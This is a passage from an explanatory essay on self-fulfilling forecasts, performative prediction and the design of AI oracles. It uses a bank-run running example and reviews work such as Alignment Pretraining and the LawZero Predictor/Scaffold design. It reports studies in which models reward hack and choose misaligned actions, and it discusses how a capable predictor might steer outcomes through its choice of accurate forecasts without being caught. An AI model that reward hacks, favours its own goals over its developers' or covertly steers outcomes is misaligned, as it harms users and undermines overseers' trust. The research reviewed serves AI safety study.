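A similar boundary appears when a language model learns from its own most common answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gives a formula for it. Suppose there are ten possible answers, all but the most common start out equally likely, and the formula's exploration coefficient is 0.2. If the model initially gives the most common answer 20% of the time, training spreads its answers evenly across all ten, but if it starts at 30%, training concentrates them on that one.

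### Making retraining forget where it started

Developers can sometimes remove this dependence by changing how the program fits its data. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Watch time depends partly on a video's quality and partly on the prediction. Suppose people watch a video for 2 minutes plus 1.5 times the predicted time. If the platform first predicts 10 minutes, people watch for 17. If it then predicts 17, they watch for 27.5, and its predictions grow without limit as this repeats.

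Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions to the squared error. With a penalty weight of δ, the program publishes the observed average divided by 1 + δ. If δ is 1, a prediction of 10 minutes for the video falls to 8.5, then 7.4, and eventually settles at 4, as it would from any other starting point. This is half the 8 minutes that people then watch. But if predictions influence watch time in the same way for every video, they become proportional to quality, so they still rank the videos correctly.

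Hardt's main results assume a straight-line response, which has at most one isolated fixed point. In the running example, a penalty can also remove the dependence on old records, but it does this by selecting a forecast. If the developers penalise distance from 0 with weight δ = 0.13, retraining leads to about 0.065 from any start, and 7.4% of the banks then fail. If they penalise distance from 1 with the same weight, retraining leads to about 0.855, and 83.6% then fail. Both forecasts are slightly inaccurate, and the developers' choice of 0 or 1 as the default determines whether the bank is safe or dangerous.

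Hardt also describes a shortcut. If the response is a straight line, the developers can work out its slope from two rounds of retraining, calculate the fixed point and skip to it. For example, if banks fail with probability 0.02 plus half the forecast, retraining moves a forecast of 0.2 to 0.12 and then 0.08. Each change is half the previous one, so the developers can go directly to 0.04. The shortcut would be a mistake in the running example. After 0.35 the next forecasts are 0.3444 and 0.3382, and the calculation gives 0.406. Ordinary retraining from 0.406 leads to 0.8, although the forecasts had been falling toward 0.1.

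### A guarantee for mixtures

Farina and Perdomo drop the assumption of weak influence. They study programs that learn from each outcome as it arrives and have "no regret", meaning that their average error eventually comes arbitrarily close to, or falls below, that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Many common training methods, including gradient descent, have this property for suitable error measures.

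Suppose the developers save every version of such a program and pick one at random for each new bank. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture becomes stable as the number of versions grows, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. The result holds however strongly forecasts influence outcomes. In the example with government rescues, where no single forecast is stable, a program that publishes the average of all past results produces a stable mixture. Its forecasts hover around 0.5, and about half the banks fail.

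But this kind of stability doesn't select among the running example's accurate forecasts. A coin toss between 0.1 and 0.8 passes the test, because its average squared error is 0.125, while the best single forecast for the same banks, 0.45, has an error of 0.2475. Every other lottery over 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 also passes. Even a coin toss between 0 and 1, neither of which is accurate, passes with an average error of 0.07, against 0.249 for the best single forecast. These mixtures pass because the test compares them only with single forecasts, which can't change with the draw.

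In practice, the mixture a program produces still depends on its path. A program that publishes the average of past results can end up near 0.1 or near 0.8, as before, and the theorem covers both cases.

### Searching for an accurate forecast before answering

A program that could predict how depositors would react to its forecast might search for an accurate one before publishing anything. In 2019, members of an online forum debated whether a program trained only to predict would do this. The researcher Abram Demski had written a parable about a prediction machine called Predict-O-Matic. John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine wouldn't search for self-fulfilling forecasts by default.

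Maxwell compares it with a stock analyst who thinks a share is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realises that this opinion would make investors sell, so the share would no longer be overvalued. The analyst then looks for a column that would still be true after people read it. Maxwell argues that this search is an extra step that ordinary prediction doesn't include. A program can't use its own forecast as evidence while still working it out, and there is no special reason for it to treat itself differently from anything else in the world.

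Other participants doubted that this would last. Lukas Finnveden agreed with Maxwell about a program that learns only from old records and then stops learning, because its forecasts can't affect its training data. But he argued that if the program keeps learning from what happens after it publishes, training should favour versions that account for their own influence, since they make smaller errors. The commenter evhub argued that even training on old records could have this effect if the records include information about the program, because a simple model would reuse its prediction machinery to represent itself instead of storing the same information twice.

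Demski thought the answer depended on the learning algorithm and the situation. He described someone who often asks the machine what they are going to do and tends to do whatever it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the two settle into a fixed point without either searching for one. A machine that partly anticipated this process might "jump ahead" and partly converge within its own calculations. Demski added that this haphazard process would give much weaker guarantees than a deliberate search.

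If a program does search, its first guess could be the failure rate from old records, the last forecast that it published, or a figure that is common in its training text. The search method matters as well:

| Search method | Forecast of bank failure |
|---|---|
| Start at 0.35 and apply f repeatedly | 0.1 |
| Start at 0.35 and use Newton's method | 0.4 |
| Repeatedly halve the range from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
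| Check every figure from 0 upward | 0.1 |

Newton's method extends the curve as a straight line from the current guess and moves to where that line would meet the diagonal. It finds 0.4, which retraining would almost never reach. The halving method tests 0.5 first, finds that the true probability would be higher than the forecast, and keeps the upper half, so the old records have no influence on its answer. A program that stops early may not find an accurate forecast. For example, applying f five times from 0.35 gets only as far as 0.316.

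A commenter called Bunthut pointed out that a program's rough model of itself could also determine which accurate forecast it publishes. Suppose the program has learned that "the box on the desk", which is the program itself, always gives the accurate forecast that leads to the most paperclips. To predict what will happen, it works out what the box will publish, and then publishes that. This makes its model of itself correct, even though nobody designed it to favor paperclips. In the running example, a program that predicts it will pick the lowest accurate forecast would publish 0.1, and one that predicts it will pick the highest would publish 0.8. This seems possible for programs trained on text about earlier versions of themselves, but nobody on the forum offered an experiment to test it.

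The researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave a model in which the program doesn't need to represent itself. The program randomly announces one of two outcomes, A or B, using the probability it currently assigns to each. A happens 99% of the time when announced, and B happens every time it is announced. The program assumes that its announcements have no effect, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. In general, Kosoy argues, a self-fulfilling prediction that starts out likely enough will reinforce itself until it displaces the others.

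In this model, the program ends up always announcing B, even if it starts out nearly sure of A. If it announces B with frequency q, B happens with frequency q + 0.01(1 − q), which is slightly more than q whenever q is below 1. The starting guess affects only how long this takes, because q = 1 is the only fixed point. An advantage of one percentage point therefore decides the outcome when nothing favors A.

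### Training text about how AI systems behave

A language model may get its first guess about its own behaviour from its training text. When someone instructs the model to act as an AI assistant, it draws on what it has read about how AI assistants act. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that speculation that AI is hard to control could become self-fulfilling in this way. It suggests filtering such text out of the training data, though this might reduce the model's general abilities.

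In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report an early test from the AI company Anthropic, which they describe as preliminary. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the developers didn't intend. They trained models on documents that discussed the tendency of Anthropic's model, Claude, to reward hack, but contained no demonstrations of it. Depending on their content, the documents could make the models reward hack more or less.

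In a larger experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training data was ordinary web text for one model and text filtered to remove most discussion of AI for another. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

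The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose between its developers' goals and its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against what its developers would want. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503.

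| Training text | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even in situations they didn't cover, while the bad examples had a small effect and only in situations they covered. One reason may be that the synthetic documents explained why the AI rejected the other action, so the model learned arguments for behaving well from the good examples, in addition to an expectation that AI systems do so.

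The four models then received the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model initially trained on only ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. But the model trained on extra bad examples now behaved better than the ordinary-text model, which counts against a simple rule that models adopt the behaviour described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

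Documents added near the end of training changed behaviour more than documents spread throughout, when measured before the further training. After the further training, the misalignment rate was 15.2% when good examples had been added only in the last 1% of the earlier training, compared with 13.2% when they ran throughout. A model's starting guess about itself may therefore depend heavily on what it reads last, as did the forecast of the program that read its bank records in order.

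There are several reasons for caution. The models were far smaller than leading ones. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, so some differences might be due to chance. Choosing between two written actions is also much easier than acting safely over a long task, and the further training was simpler than what leading companies use. The good examples also didn't prevent a known problem in which training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it behave badly in general.

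These experiments test only part of the mechanism at work in the bank, namely whether a description of AI behaviour changes that behaviour. For a description to select one of several self-fulfilling outcomes, the behaviour would also have to change the next model's training data, and the combined effect would have to be strong enough for more than one description to stay accurate. Tice and colleagues didn't test this loop, because they wrote the documents themselves and trained each model once. Their result is therefore closer to Merton's self-fulfilling rumour than to a choice among several accurate forecasts.

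Hardt's analysis of models that train on text from earlier models suggests when the loop would matter. Suppose people wrote 20% of each new model's training text, the previous model generated the other 80%, and each new model reproduces the behaviour described in that text. After ten generations, only about 11% of the first model's influence remains, and the models' behaviour approaches what people described. This assumes that people's writing stays the same whatever the models do. If people write about how current models behave, their text also passes that behaviour on, and the first model's influence could last much longer.

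## Which criteria still work for a single predictor

Economists and game theorists devised most of these criteria for groups of people who have money at stake and need to match each other's choices. A program trained to forecast bank failures has no money at stake and no one to match. Some of the criteria still apply to a single predictor, but others require more than one player.

### Selection among the readers comes first

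The reaction function f gives one true probability for each published forecast. It therefore assumes that readers respond to each forecast in only one way, although they may have had several to choose from.

Suppose an agency publishes the probability that each of the two depositors with 100 dollars will withdraw. A depositor stays only if she thinks the other has at least a 5/7 chance of staying. If both take the forecast literally, both stay when it is below 2/7 and both withdraw when it is above 2/7, so forecasts of 0 and 1 are accurate. A forecast of 2/7 leaves them indifferent, and it is also accurate if each then withdraws with exactly that probability. If the depositors instead ignore the agency and always make the risk-dominant choice, which is to withdraw, the only accurate forecast is 1. If they ignore the agency and always choose the equilibrium that is better for both, where both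 stay, the only accurate forecast is 0.

Each of these habits is rational for a depositor who expects the other to share it, and each produces a different f. Payoff dominance, risk dominance and private information can therefore affect what a predictor publishes, even though they don't describe the predictor, because they help determine how its readers respond. In the investment game, a precise public estimate of 0.4 could lead nearly everyone or nearly nobody to invest, so f doesn't exist until investors settle on one response.

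*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which forecasters move first and the public responds. It represents the public's response with the function that links forecasts to data, and leaves studying both sides together to future work. Most research on prediction makes the same simplification and takes the way the public responds as given. In the running example, that still leaves the predictor with three accurate forecasts to choose from.

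### What each criterion needs

Stability under learning needs f and a predictor that revises its forecasts. The local reasoning test needs only f, but the argument for it is weaker for a single predictor. Depositors worry about 0.4 because they can't be sure that the others expect exactly 0.4. A lone predictor has no such uncertainty about its own forecast, so if it knows f, it can publish 0.4 and be right.

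This holds even if the predictor's knowledge of f is slightly wrong. Suppose the true probability is half a percentage point higher than the predictor thinks, whatever it publishes. If it publishes 0.4, 40.5% of the banks fail, which is the same size of error it would make at 0.1 or 0.8. The instability of 0.4 matters only if the predictor then corrects its forecast and publishes again, so stability gives no reason to exclude 0.4 for a program that answers once.

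Rare mistakes can select a forecast for a single predictor that keeps learning, because chance results can move its forecast just as mistakes would. Suppose a program rates one bank at a time and moves its forecast a hundredth of the way toward each result. Occasionally, a run of unusual results carries the forecast across 0.4. By a standard approximation, it takes about 140,000 banks on average to get from 0.1 to 0.8 and about four times as many to get back, so the forecast spends roughly 80% of its time above 0.4. As the steps get smaller, that share approaches 100%, but moving between 0.1 and 0.8 takes far more banks.

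With only one player, payoff dominance means choosing the option with the highest payoff. If the payoff is a symmetric score, 0.1 is the best of the accurate forecasts, though a program trying to maximize its score would publish an inaccurate one. If the payoff is the depositors' money, 0.1 is also best, but somebody has to make that money the program's goal.

Risk dominance has no single-player version, because it depends on what a player would lose by guessing wrong about what someone else will do. Global games don't work either, because ruling out all but one outcome depends on people's doubts about what others have seen. A lone program may have only a noisy estimate of the bank's condition, but that isn't enough.

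With a single program as the predictor, the random public signal is replaced by a random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. This is simpler than coordinating a crowd with a signal, because depositors only have to read the published figure and don't need to watch the seed or agree on its meaning. But using a seed doesn't explain why the program assigns 0.1 to some seeds and 0.8 to others.

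Focal points lose more of their usefulness with a single predictor, because it has no other predictor's choice to match. It may still be more likely to give some answers, such as a round number or a figure that appears often in its training data, but models trained on different data might favour different figures.

| Criterion | What it needs besides f | Result for a lone predictor |
|---|---|---|
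| Stability under learning | Repeated revision | 0.1 or 0.8, depending on the start |
| Local reasoning test | Nothing | Keeps 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Simplicity | A measure of complexity | No choice, since all three are constants |
| Ruling out explosive paths | Forecasts for later years | Doesn't apply to a single event |
| Rare mistakes | Repeated revision with some noise | Mostly 0.8, over a very long time |
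| Payoff dominance | Payoffs | 0.1, for a symmetric score or for depositors' money |
| Risk dominance | At least two players with payoffs | Doesn't apply |
| Global games | Several players with private information | Doesn't apply |
| Random signals | A random seed | Whatever the seed selects |
| Focal points | Data in which one figure stands out | That figure, if it is accurate |

### Splitting the predictor in two

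Risk dominance could apply to a single predictor if the predictor were treated as two players. Oesterheld and colleagues define such a game, which also appears in earlier work by Treutlein and Hudson. One player chooses the forecast, p, and the other chooses the predictor's belief about the outcome, q. The first receives the expected score of p when the true probability is q, and the second receives the expected score of q when the true probability is f(p).

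Under a strictly proper score, the first player does best by choosing p = q and the second by choosing q = f(p). Both conditions hold exactly when p = q = f(p), so the Nash equilibria are the fixed points of f.

Treutlein and Hudson suggest that the players could be two parts of one program, one that makes predictions and one that updates beliefs. The game could also describe a program that follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions only by what they cause. If the program doesn't regard f(p) as something its report causes, it takes that probability as given when choosing p. So the only reports it would still endorse after choosing them are the fixed points.

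The two players have to move at the same time. If the first player knew that q would adjust to p, it would take its own influence into account when maximising the score, and would choose p = 0 under the quadratic score.

Oesterheld and colleagues use the game to show which forecasts are equilibria, not to choose among them. But it is easy to calculate what the criteria would select if each player could choose only 0.1 or 0.8:

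| | Both choose 0.1 | Both choose 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score for each player | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Loss from switching alone | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Logarithmic score for each player | −0.325 | −0.500 |
| Loss from switching alone | 1.146 | 1.363 |

Payoff dominance selects 0.1 under both scores. Under the quadratic score, the product of the two players' losses from deviating is 0.24 in both equilibria, so risk dominance selects neither. Under the logarithmic score, the product is about 1.31 at 0.1 and 1.86 at 0.8, so risk dominance selects 0.8. The logarithmic score penalises a forecast of 0.1 very heavily when 80% of the banks fail, so the players lose more by deviating from 0.8 than from 0.1.

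This verdict probably does not describe anything a real predictor does. For one thing, it depends on leaving out 0.4. Under the logarithmic score, a player who switches alone from 0.4 to 0.1 loses 0.311, while one who switches from 0.1 to 0.4 loses 0.226. Switching from 0.4 to 0.8 loses 0.382, and the reverse loses 0.335. So 0.4 risk-dominates both 0.1 and 0.8, although it has the lowest score of the three and repeated correction moves the forecast away from it.

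The second player's payoff is also arbitrary. Treutlein and Hudson use squared error, but point out that any measure of error that is smallest when q equals f(p) would work. Doubling the penalty for a wrong belief whenever the true probability is below 0.5 leaves both players' best responses unchanged, so the program would behave as before. But risk dominance would then select 0.1 under either score.

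A player who was unsure about the other would also not have to choose 0.1 or 0.8. If the forecasting part thought the belief was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8, its best report would be 0.45 under either score. The true probability would then be 0.456, and further rounds of adjustment would lead to 0.8. If it thought 0.1 had a 60% chance, it would report 0.38, and further rounds would lead to 0.1. The final forecast depends on which side of 0.4 the report falls on, and the losses in the table don't affect that.

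If the players take turns responding to each other's latest choice, the process is the same as repeated correction. Gradual training also moves in the same direction under the quadratic and logarithmic scores, because the direction of the average adjustment depends only on whether f(p) is above or below p. Switching from the quadratic to the logarithmic score can change how fast such a program reaches 0.1, but doesn't make it move toward 0.8.

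Oesterheld and colleagues say the selected fixed point will depend on the starting guess and the details of the search. They regard this as safer than having a program choose the fixed point to pursue a goal. That is a reasonable argument against letting a program maximise its score, but it doesn't help much if the starting guess happens to be 0.45.

### Several predictors

The players are real when several predictors forecast the same event. Narang and colleagues give the example of navigation apps that forecast travel times. Drivers choose their routes after seeing the forecasts, so the apps jointly influence how long each journey takes.

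Suppose two agencies rate the bank in the running example and depositors respond to the average of their forecasts. A one-point change in one agency's forecast moves the average by only half a point, so it changes the true probability by at most 0.56 points. Each agency therefore has only one accurate forecast, given what the other publishes. That forecast is 0.1 if the other publishes 0.1 and 0.8 if the other publishes 0.8. Together, the agencies still have the same three accurate forecasts as before, and they are in a coordination game, like the depositors.

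We can now use payoff dominance and risk dominance to compare what the agencies stand to lose. Suppose again that each can choose only 0.1 or 0.8. If they choose differently, the average is 0.45, the bank fails with probability 0.456, and each agency's quadratic score is about 0.63. An agency loses 0.276 by switching from 0.1 while the other stays, and 0.215 by switching from 0.8. Both criteria select 0.1, and they also select it under the logarithmic score. The answer was different for the split predictor because one of its players could change the forecast without changing the belief it was scored against. When an agency changes its forecast, depositors respond, which changes the true probability of failure.

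Both agencies might still settle on 0.8, for example if they start after a crisis. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions research on a related risk, which is that connected predictions can lead to poor collective outcomes even when the models are accurate.

When there are many predictors, each has less reason to distort its forecast. *Performative Power* (2022) shows that as the number of firms grows and each firm's influence shrinks, an equilibrium in which all firms act alike approaches a performatively stable point. In the running example, a single agency that optimizes its quadratic score publishes 0. If there are 100 agencies with equal influence, and each takes its own influence into account, they can reach an equilibrium at about 0.086, after which 8.9% of the banks fail. But they can also reach equilibria near 0.4 and 0.8, so competition makes the forecasts more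 accurate without determining which one is selected.

Copies of one program may not compete in this way. If 100 copies receive the same question and data, they will all publish the same figure. If each copy treats the others' forecasts as fixed, they could settle at 0.086, like the separate agencies. If each copy accounts for the fact that they will all answer alike, and that their shared answer therefore determines the average, they could publish 0. But if the copies use different random seeds, half might publish 0.1 and half 0.8, and none would be accurate.

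With several predictors, the conditions for a single equilibrium resemble those for one predictor, but they also depend on who influences whom. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) use a matrix to record how strongly each predictor's model can affect which model is best for every predictor, including itself. They calculate the matrix's spectral radius, which is roughly the factor by which errors eventually grow or shrink with each round of retraining. If the spectral radius is below 1, there is exactly one stable set of models, and repeated retraining converges to it.

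For the two agencies, using the steepest slope of f, each entry in the matrix is 0.56 and the spectral radius is 1.12. With ten agencies sharing the same readers, each entry falls to 0.112, but the spectral radius is still 1.12. Adding agencies doesn't remove the extra equilibria unless depositors also respond less to the average. When the spectral radius is above 1, there is no general guarantee that retraining will succeed, but it still can, and here the agencies do settle on a shared forecast. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems just above this threshold in which any predictors that learn only from their own local information keep accumulating losses, at least for a limited number of rounds.

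The matrix is most useful when predictors affect one another unevenly. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, describe banks that use models to approve loans. If one bank becomes stricter, more applicants turn to the others, which changes the data their models learn from. Suppose four banks form a ring, and a one-point error in each bank's forecast changes only the next bank's default rate, by 0.8 points. The effect is only 0.41 points when it returns to the first bank, so errors die out. The spectral radius is 0.8, which is low enough to guarantee a single equilibrium. An earlier test by Narang and colleagues combines all the influences into one number, regardless of how they are arranged. It gives 1.6 here, which is too high to guarantee one.

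Predictors that would each settle on an accurate forecast alone can also fail to settle together when each adds its own readers. Suppose a journey takes 30 minutes when every navigation app forecasts 30, and each extra minute in any app's forecast deters enough drivers to shorten the journey by 0.8 minutes. With one app, a forecast of 31 leads to a journey of 29.2 minutes, and if the app publishes each result as its next forecast, the errors shrink. With three apps that all forecast 31, the journey takes 27.6 minutes. If all three then forecast 27.6, the next journey takes 35.8 minutes, and the swings keep growing, although 30 is the only accurate forecast and each app would have reached it alone.

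As in the farmers' market, the swings die out if each app corrects only a small part of its latest error. Piliouras and Yu prove in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) that predictors of the same outcome can go from stability to instability, and eventually to chaos, if they update their models too aggressively.

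## Who or what should choose among accurate forecasts

If a predictor's starting guess or its rivals determine which forecast it settles on, it may publish a 0.8 probability of a bank run when 0.1 would have been just as accurate and far safer for depositors. Researchers who study AI oracles have proposed several ways to make this choice deliberately or to avoid making it. They also worry that a capable system that can pick any accurate forecast could use that freedom to bring about outcomes that its training happened to favour, and that checking its accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

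### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

One way to get a single answer is to ask about a world in which the forecast has no effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a "counterfactual oracle" that has a reason to answer this question honestly:

1. The oracle records its forecast before anyone sees it.
2. Occasionally, at random, the operators hide the forecast for good. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.
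3. The rest of the time, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the forecast.

The oracle is rewarded only for hidden forecasts, which can't affect the bank. It therefore does best by reporting the baseline, the probability of failure when depositors see no forecast. If the baseline is 0.3, it reports 0.3, regardless of the bank's three fixed points.

Forecasts of what would happen if no one acted on them suit warnings particularly well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because someone acted on them. Suppose a regulator rescues every bank whose forecast probability of failure is above 0.2, and a certain bank would fail with probability 0.3 if it were not rescued. No published forecast for this bank is accurate, because any forecast above 0.2 leads to a rescue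 that prevents the failure, and any other forecast leaves a 30% chance of failure. The regulator still needs to know that the probability of failure without a rescue is 0.3.

Heitzig objects that people who read the answer are not in the world it describes. A depositor who reads 0.3 wants to know how safe her money is now that everyone has read 0.3. This hardly matters in the running example, because 29% of the banks fail after everyone reads 0.3. For any baseline between 0.1 and 0.8, the error is at most about two percentage points.

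The error can be much larger in other cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The accurate public forecast for that company was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

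The method also requires real cases in which nobody gets a forecast. An agency that rates 10,000 banks and hides one forecast in 100 has only 100 results to learn from, and a failure rate estimated from them would typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points. Depositors who normally see a forecast may also treat its absence as bad news. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only in the model that the system uses for planning, so no real answers are withheld. The accuracy of those answers is then limited by how well the model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

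Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest a test for good questions to ask oracles whose answers people always read. A question passes if the best answer on a fixed list is the same whether or not anyone hears an answer. Suppose the list contains only 0.1 and 0.8, and the oracle gets the quadratic score. If the baseline is 0.3, the question passes because 0.1 scores best either way. If the baseline is 0.5, the question fails because 0.8 scores best when nobody hears an answer, but 0.1 does when depositors hear one.

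### Choosing without regard to consequences

Operators who want a forecast that stays accurate after publication could draw one of the fixed points at random. The predictor then makes no choice, and outsiders can check the draw if it is public. But the lottery exposes depositors to a bad outcome that the agency could have avoided without losing accuracy. If 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 are equally likely to be drawn, 43% of the banks fail on average, compared with 10% if the agency always publishes 0.1.

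Equal chances aren't obviously neutral, either. If the operators leave out 0.4 because it is unstable, and weight 0.1 and 0.8 by the widths of their basins of attraction, the average rises to 52%. Someone has to set these odds and allow only one draw per bank, since a user who can keep asking until 0.1 comes up makes the choice herself.

Another approach that ignores consequences is to pick whichever consistent prediction "commits the least about the future", as *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests in a footnote. The paper comes from LawZero, which is developing an AI system intended to be highly intelligent without having goals of its own. If the prediction that commits the least is the most uncertain one, this rule selects 0.4, the closest of the three to 0.5. The choice then doesn't depend on luck or on a view about whether bank failures are bad, but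 it leads to 300 more failures per thousand banks than 0.1 does.

### A separate layer with written criteria

Four months later, another paper from the same project, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), allowed the choice to depend on harm. It divides the system into the Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold, the code around the Predictor that decides what to publish. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its published forecasts.

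Before publishing a figure q, the Scaffold can query the Predictor for the probability that the bank would fail if the system published q. The Predictor has to treat q as an intervention, meaning a figure set from outside. Otherwise, its estimate might be higher for q = 0.8 just because agencies usually publish 0.8 for banks with bad loans. In the running example, the correct answer is f(q).

The paper's performative prediction consistency constraint requires q to equal the Predictor's answer to this question. For the bank, q must be one of the three fixed points. In cases where no figure satisfies the constraint, the Scaffold can publish one that comes close.

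When several figures satisfy the constraint, the Scaffold has to choose one. Bengio and colleagues require every such decision outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. These can include how well the Predictor fits its data, how closely a figure satisfies the constraint, and how likely a specified harm would be after publication. Of these, only the likelihood of harm can distinguish the bank's three forecasts, since all three come from the same Predictor and satisfy the constraint exactly. If the specified harm is the bank's failure, the Scaffold publishes 0.1.

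The Scaffold also includes a guardrail that blocks a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of the harm, ln[p/(1 − p)], by a set amount. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the baseline probability, without publication, is 0.3. Publishing 0.8 would raise the log-odds by 2.2, so the guardrail blocks it. Publishing 0.4 would raise them by only 0.44, and publishing 0.1 would lower them, so both are allowed. If the baseline were 0.05, even 0.1 would raise the log-odds by 0.75, and the system would publish nothing.

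The best argument for using written criteria is that something has to determine which forecast is chosen, and people can read and dispute these criteria. The criteria can also favour the safer forecast, as Manso's proposed fee for rating agencies would.

The main objection to choosing the less harmful forecast is that somebody has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues think people should define it, but they call this a very difficult question and don't resolve it. Bank failures are an easy case. A referendum is harder. Suppose voters tend to stay at home when a forecast shows their side behind, so that forecasts of a 30% and a 70% chance of passing are both accurate. Choosing the less harmful forecast then means deciding which side is more likely to win.

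### Safeguard or steering

A tie-breaking rule has much more influence when a predictor uses it repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that repeatedly moves one step right or left. Suppose it starts at 0 and moves once a day, and the chance of a move right equals the published forecast of that chance, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is then accurate. If the predictor publishes 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above, the number will take about 20 days on average to reach 10 and will then stay nearby.

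LawZero's planned training for the Predictor should make this behaviour unlikely. The training must treat mirror-image futures alike, so it can't favour a pull toward 10 over an equal pull toward −10. However, it doesn't exclude a pull toward 0, and it offers little protection in the bank example, because failure and survival aren't mirror images.

The Scaffold can also steer the number, but it does so openly. If the specified harm is that the number reaches −10, the safest accurate forecast is 3/4 every day, and after 100 days the number will have moved about 50 steps to the right. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail is deliberately sensitive to consequences, and that a whole system can be an agent even if its Predictor isn't one.

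Choosing the less harmful forecast is a form of steering, and whether a pure predictor should avoid it depends on why steering is objectionable. Heitzig worries about discretion that a capable system could learn to exploit. If people specify in advance a preference for fewer bank failures, the system has much less discretion than if it picks for itself. Ignoring the consequences doesn't remove them, since an agency that publishes a forecast of 0.8 after a coin toss causes as many failures as one that picks 0.8 on purpose.

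The case for a harm criterion therefore seems strong for the bank, where almost everyone agrees which outcome is worse. It is weaker for the referendum, and for long series of forecasts whose small effects add up. The case also depends on how well the Predictor can estimate what would happen after forecasts nobody has published. An agency that has only published figures near 0.8 has no direct evidence of what would happen if it published 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accuracy of such estimates an open problem.

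### Reporting a range fixed by a rule

Heitzig would instead have the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on whether outcomes are good or bad. The reaction function must then cover sets as well as single probabilities, so let f(C) be the true probability after the oracle announces the set C. Announcing the empty set amounts to refusing to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline probability.

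A set is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C},

where the parts include the whole set and the empty set. Suppose the oracle announces "between 0.1 and 0.3". Some readers may narrow this to 0.2, and others may ignore it. Strong self-consistency means that whichever part of the answer readers act on, the resulting probability is still in the set. It also means that the set contains no figure that couldn't come about in this way.

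Several sets can meet this condition, and the rule is to report the smallest. The search for it starts with the empty set and repeatedly replaces the current set with all the probabilities that could result from its parts. A larger set has more parts, so no step removes a figure. For operations of this kind, a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees a smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged, called the least fixed point. This set lies inside every other strongly self-consistent set, so the oracle has no choice to make. The rule also gives the same answer if someone asks about survival instead of failure, unlike a rule such as "report the lowest accurate figure".

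For a single event, Heitzig restricts the answer to an interval and makes two assumptions. The first is that f is continuous and never falls as the announced figure rises, which is true in the running example. The second, "no overshoot", is that announcing a range never leads to a probability outside those that its individual figures would lead to. Heitzig proves that the smallest interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach starting from the baseline.

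With a baseline of 0.3, the interval starts as that single point. Announcing 0.3 leads to 0.29, so the interval has to include 0.29. Announcing 0.29 leads to 0.279, and the interval keeps extending this way down to 0.1. An even-handed variant reports the smallest strongly self-consistent interval that contains the baseline and every accurate single forecast.

| Baseline | Plain rule | Even-handed variant |
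|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| 0.39 | 0.1 to 0.39 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| 0.41 | 0.41 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.8 |

The plain rule can leave out forecasts that readers would care about. In the startup example, the accurate forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the baseline is 0.4. Heitzig also assumes that a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome toward 0.4. If the report need not be an interval, the plain rule then reports everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few scattered values up to 0.40 that appear because the founder's reaction breaks the no-overshoot condition. It omits 0.8 and 0.9 because the baseline is in the basin of 0.1. The even-handed variant reports 0.1 to 0.9.

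Heitzig defends such omissions by arguing that someone who started from the baseline and kept correcting the forecast would never reach the other fixed points. That is true, but a founder deciding whether to give up would surely want to know that 0.9 could also have been accurate.

### Whether the rule removes the choice

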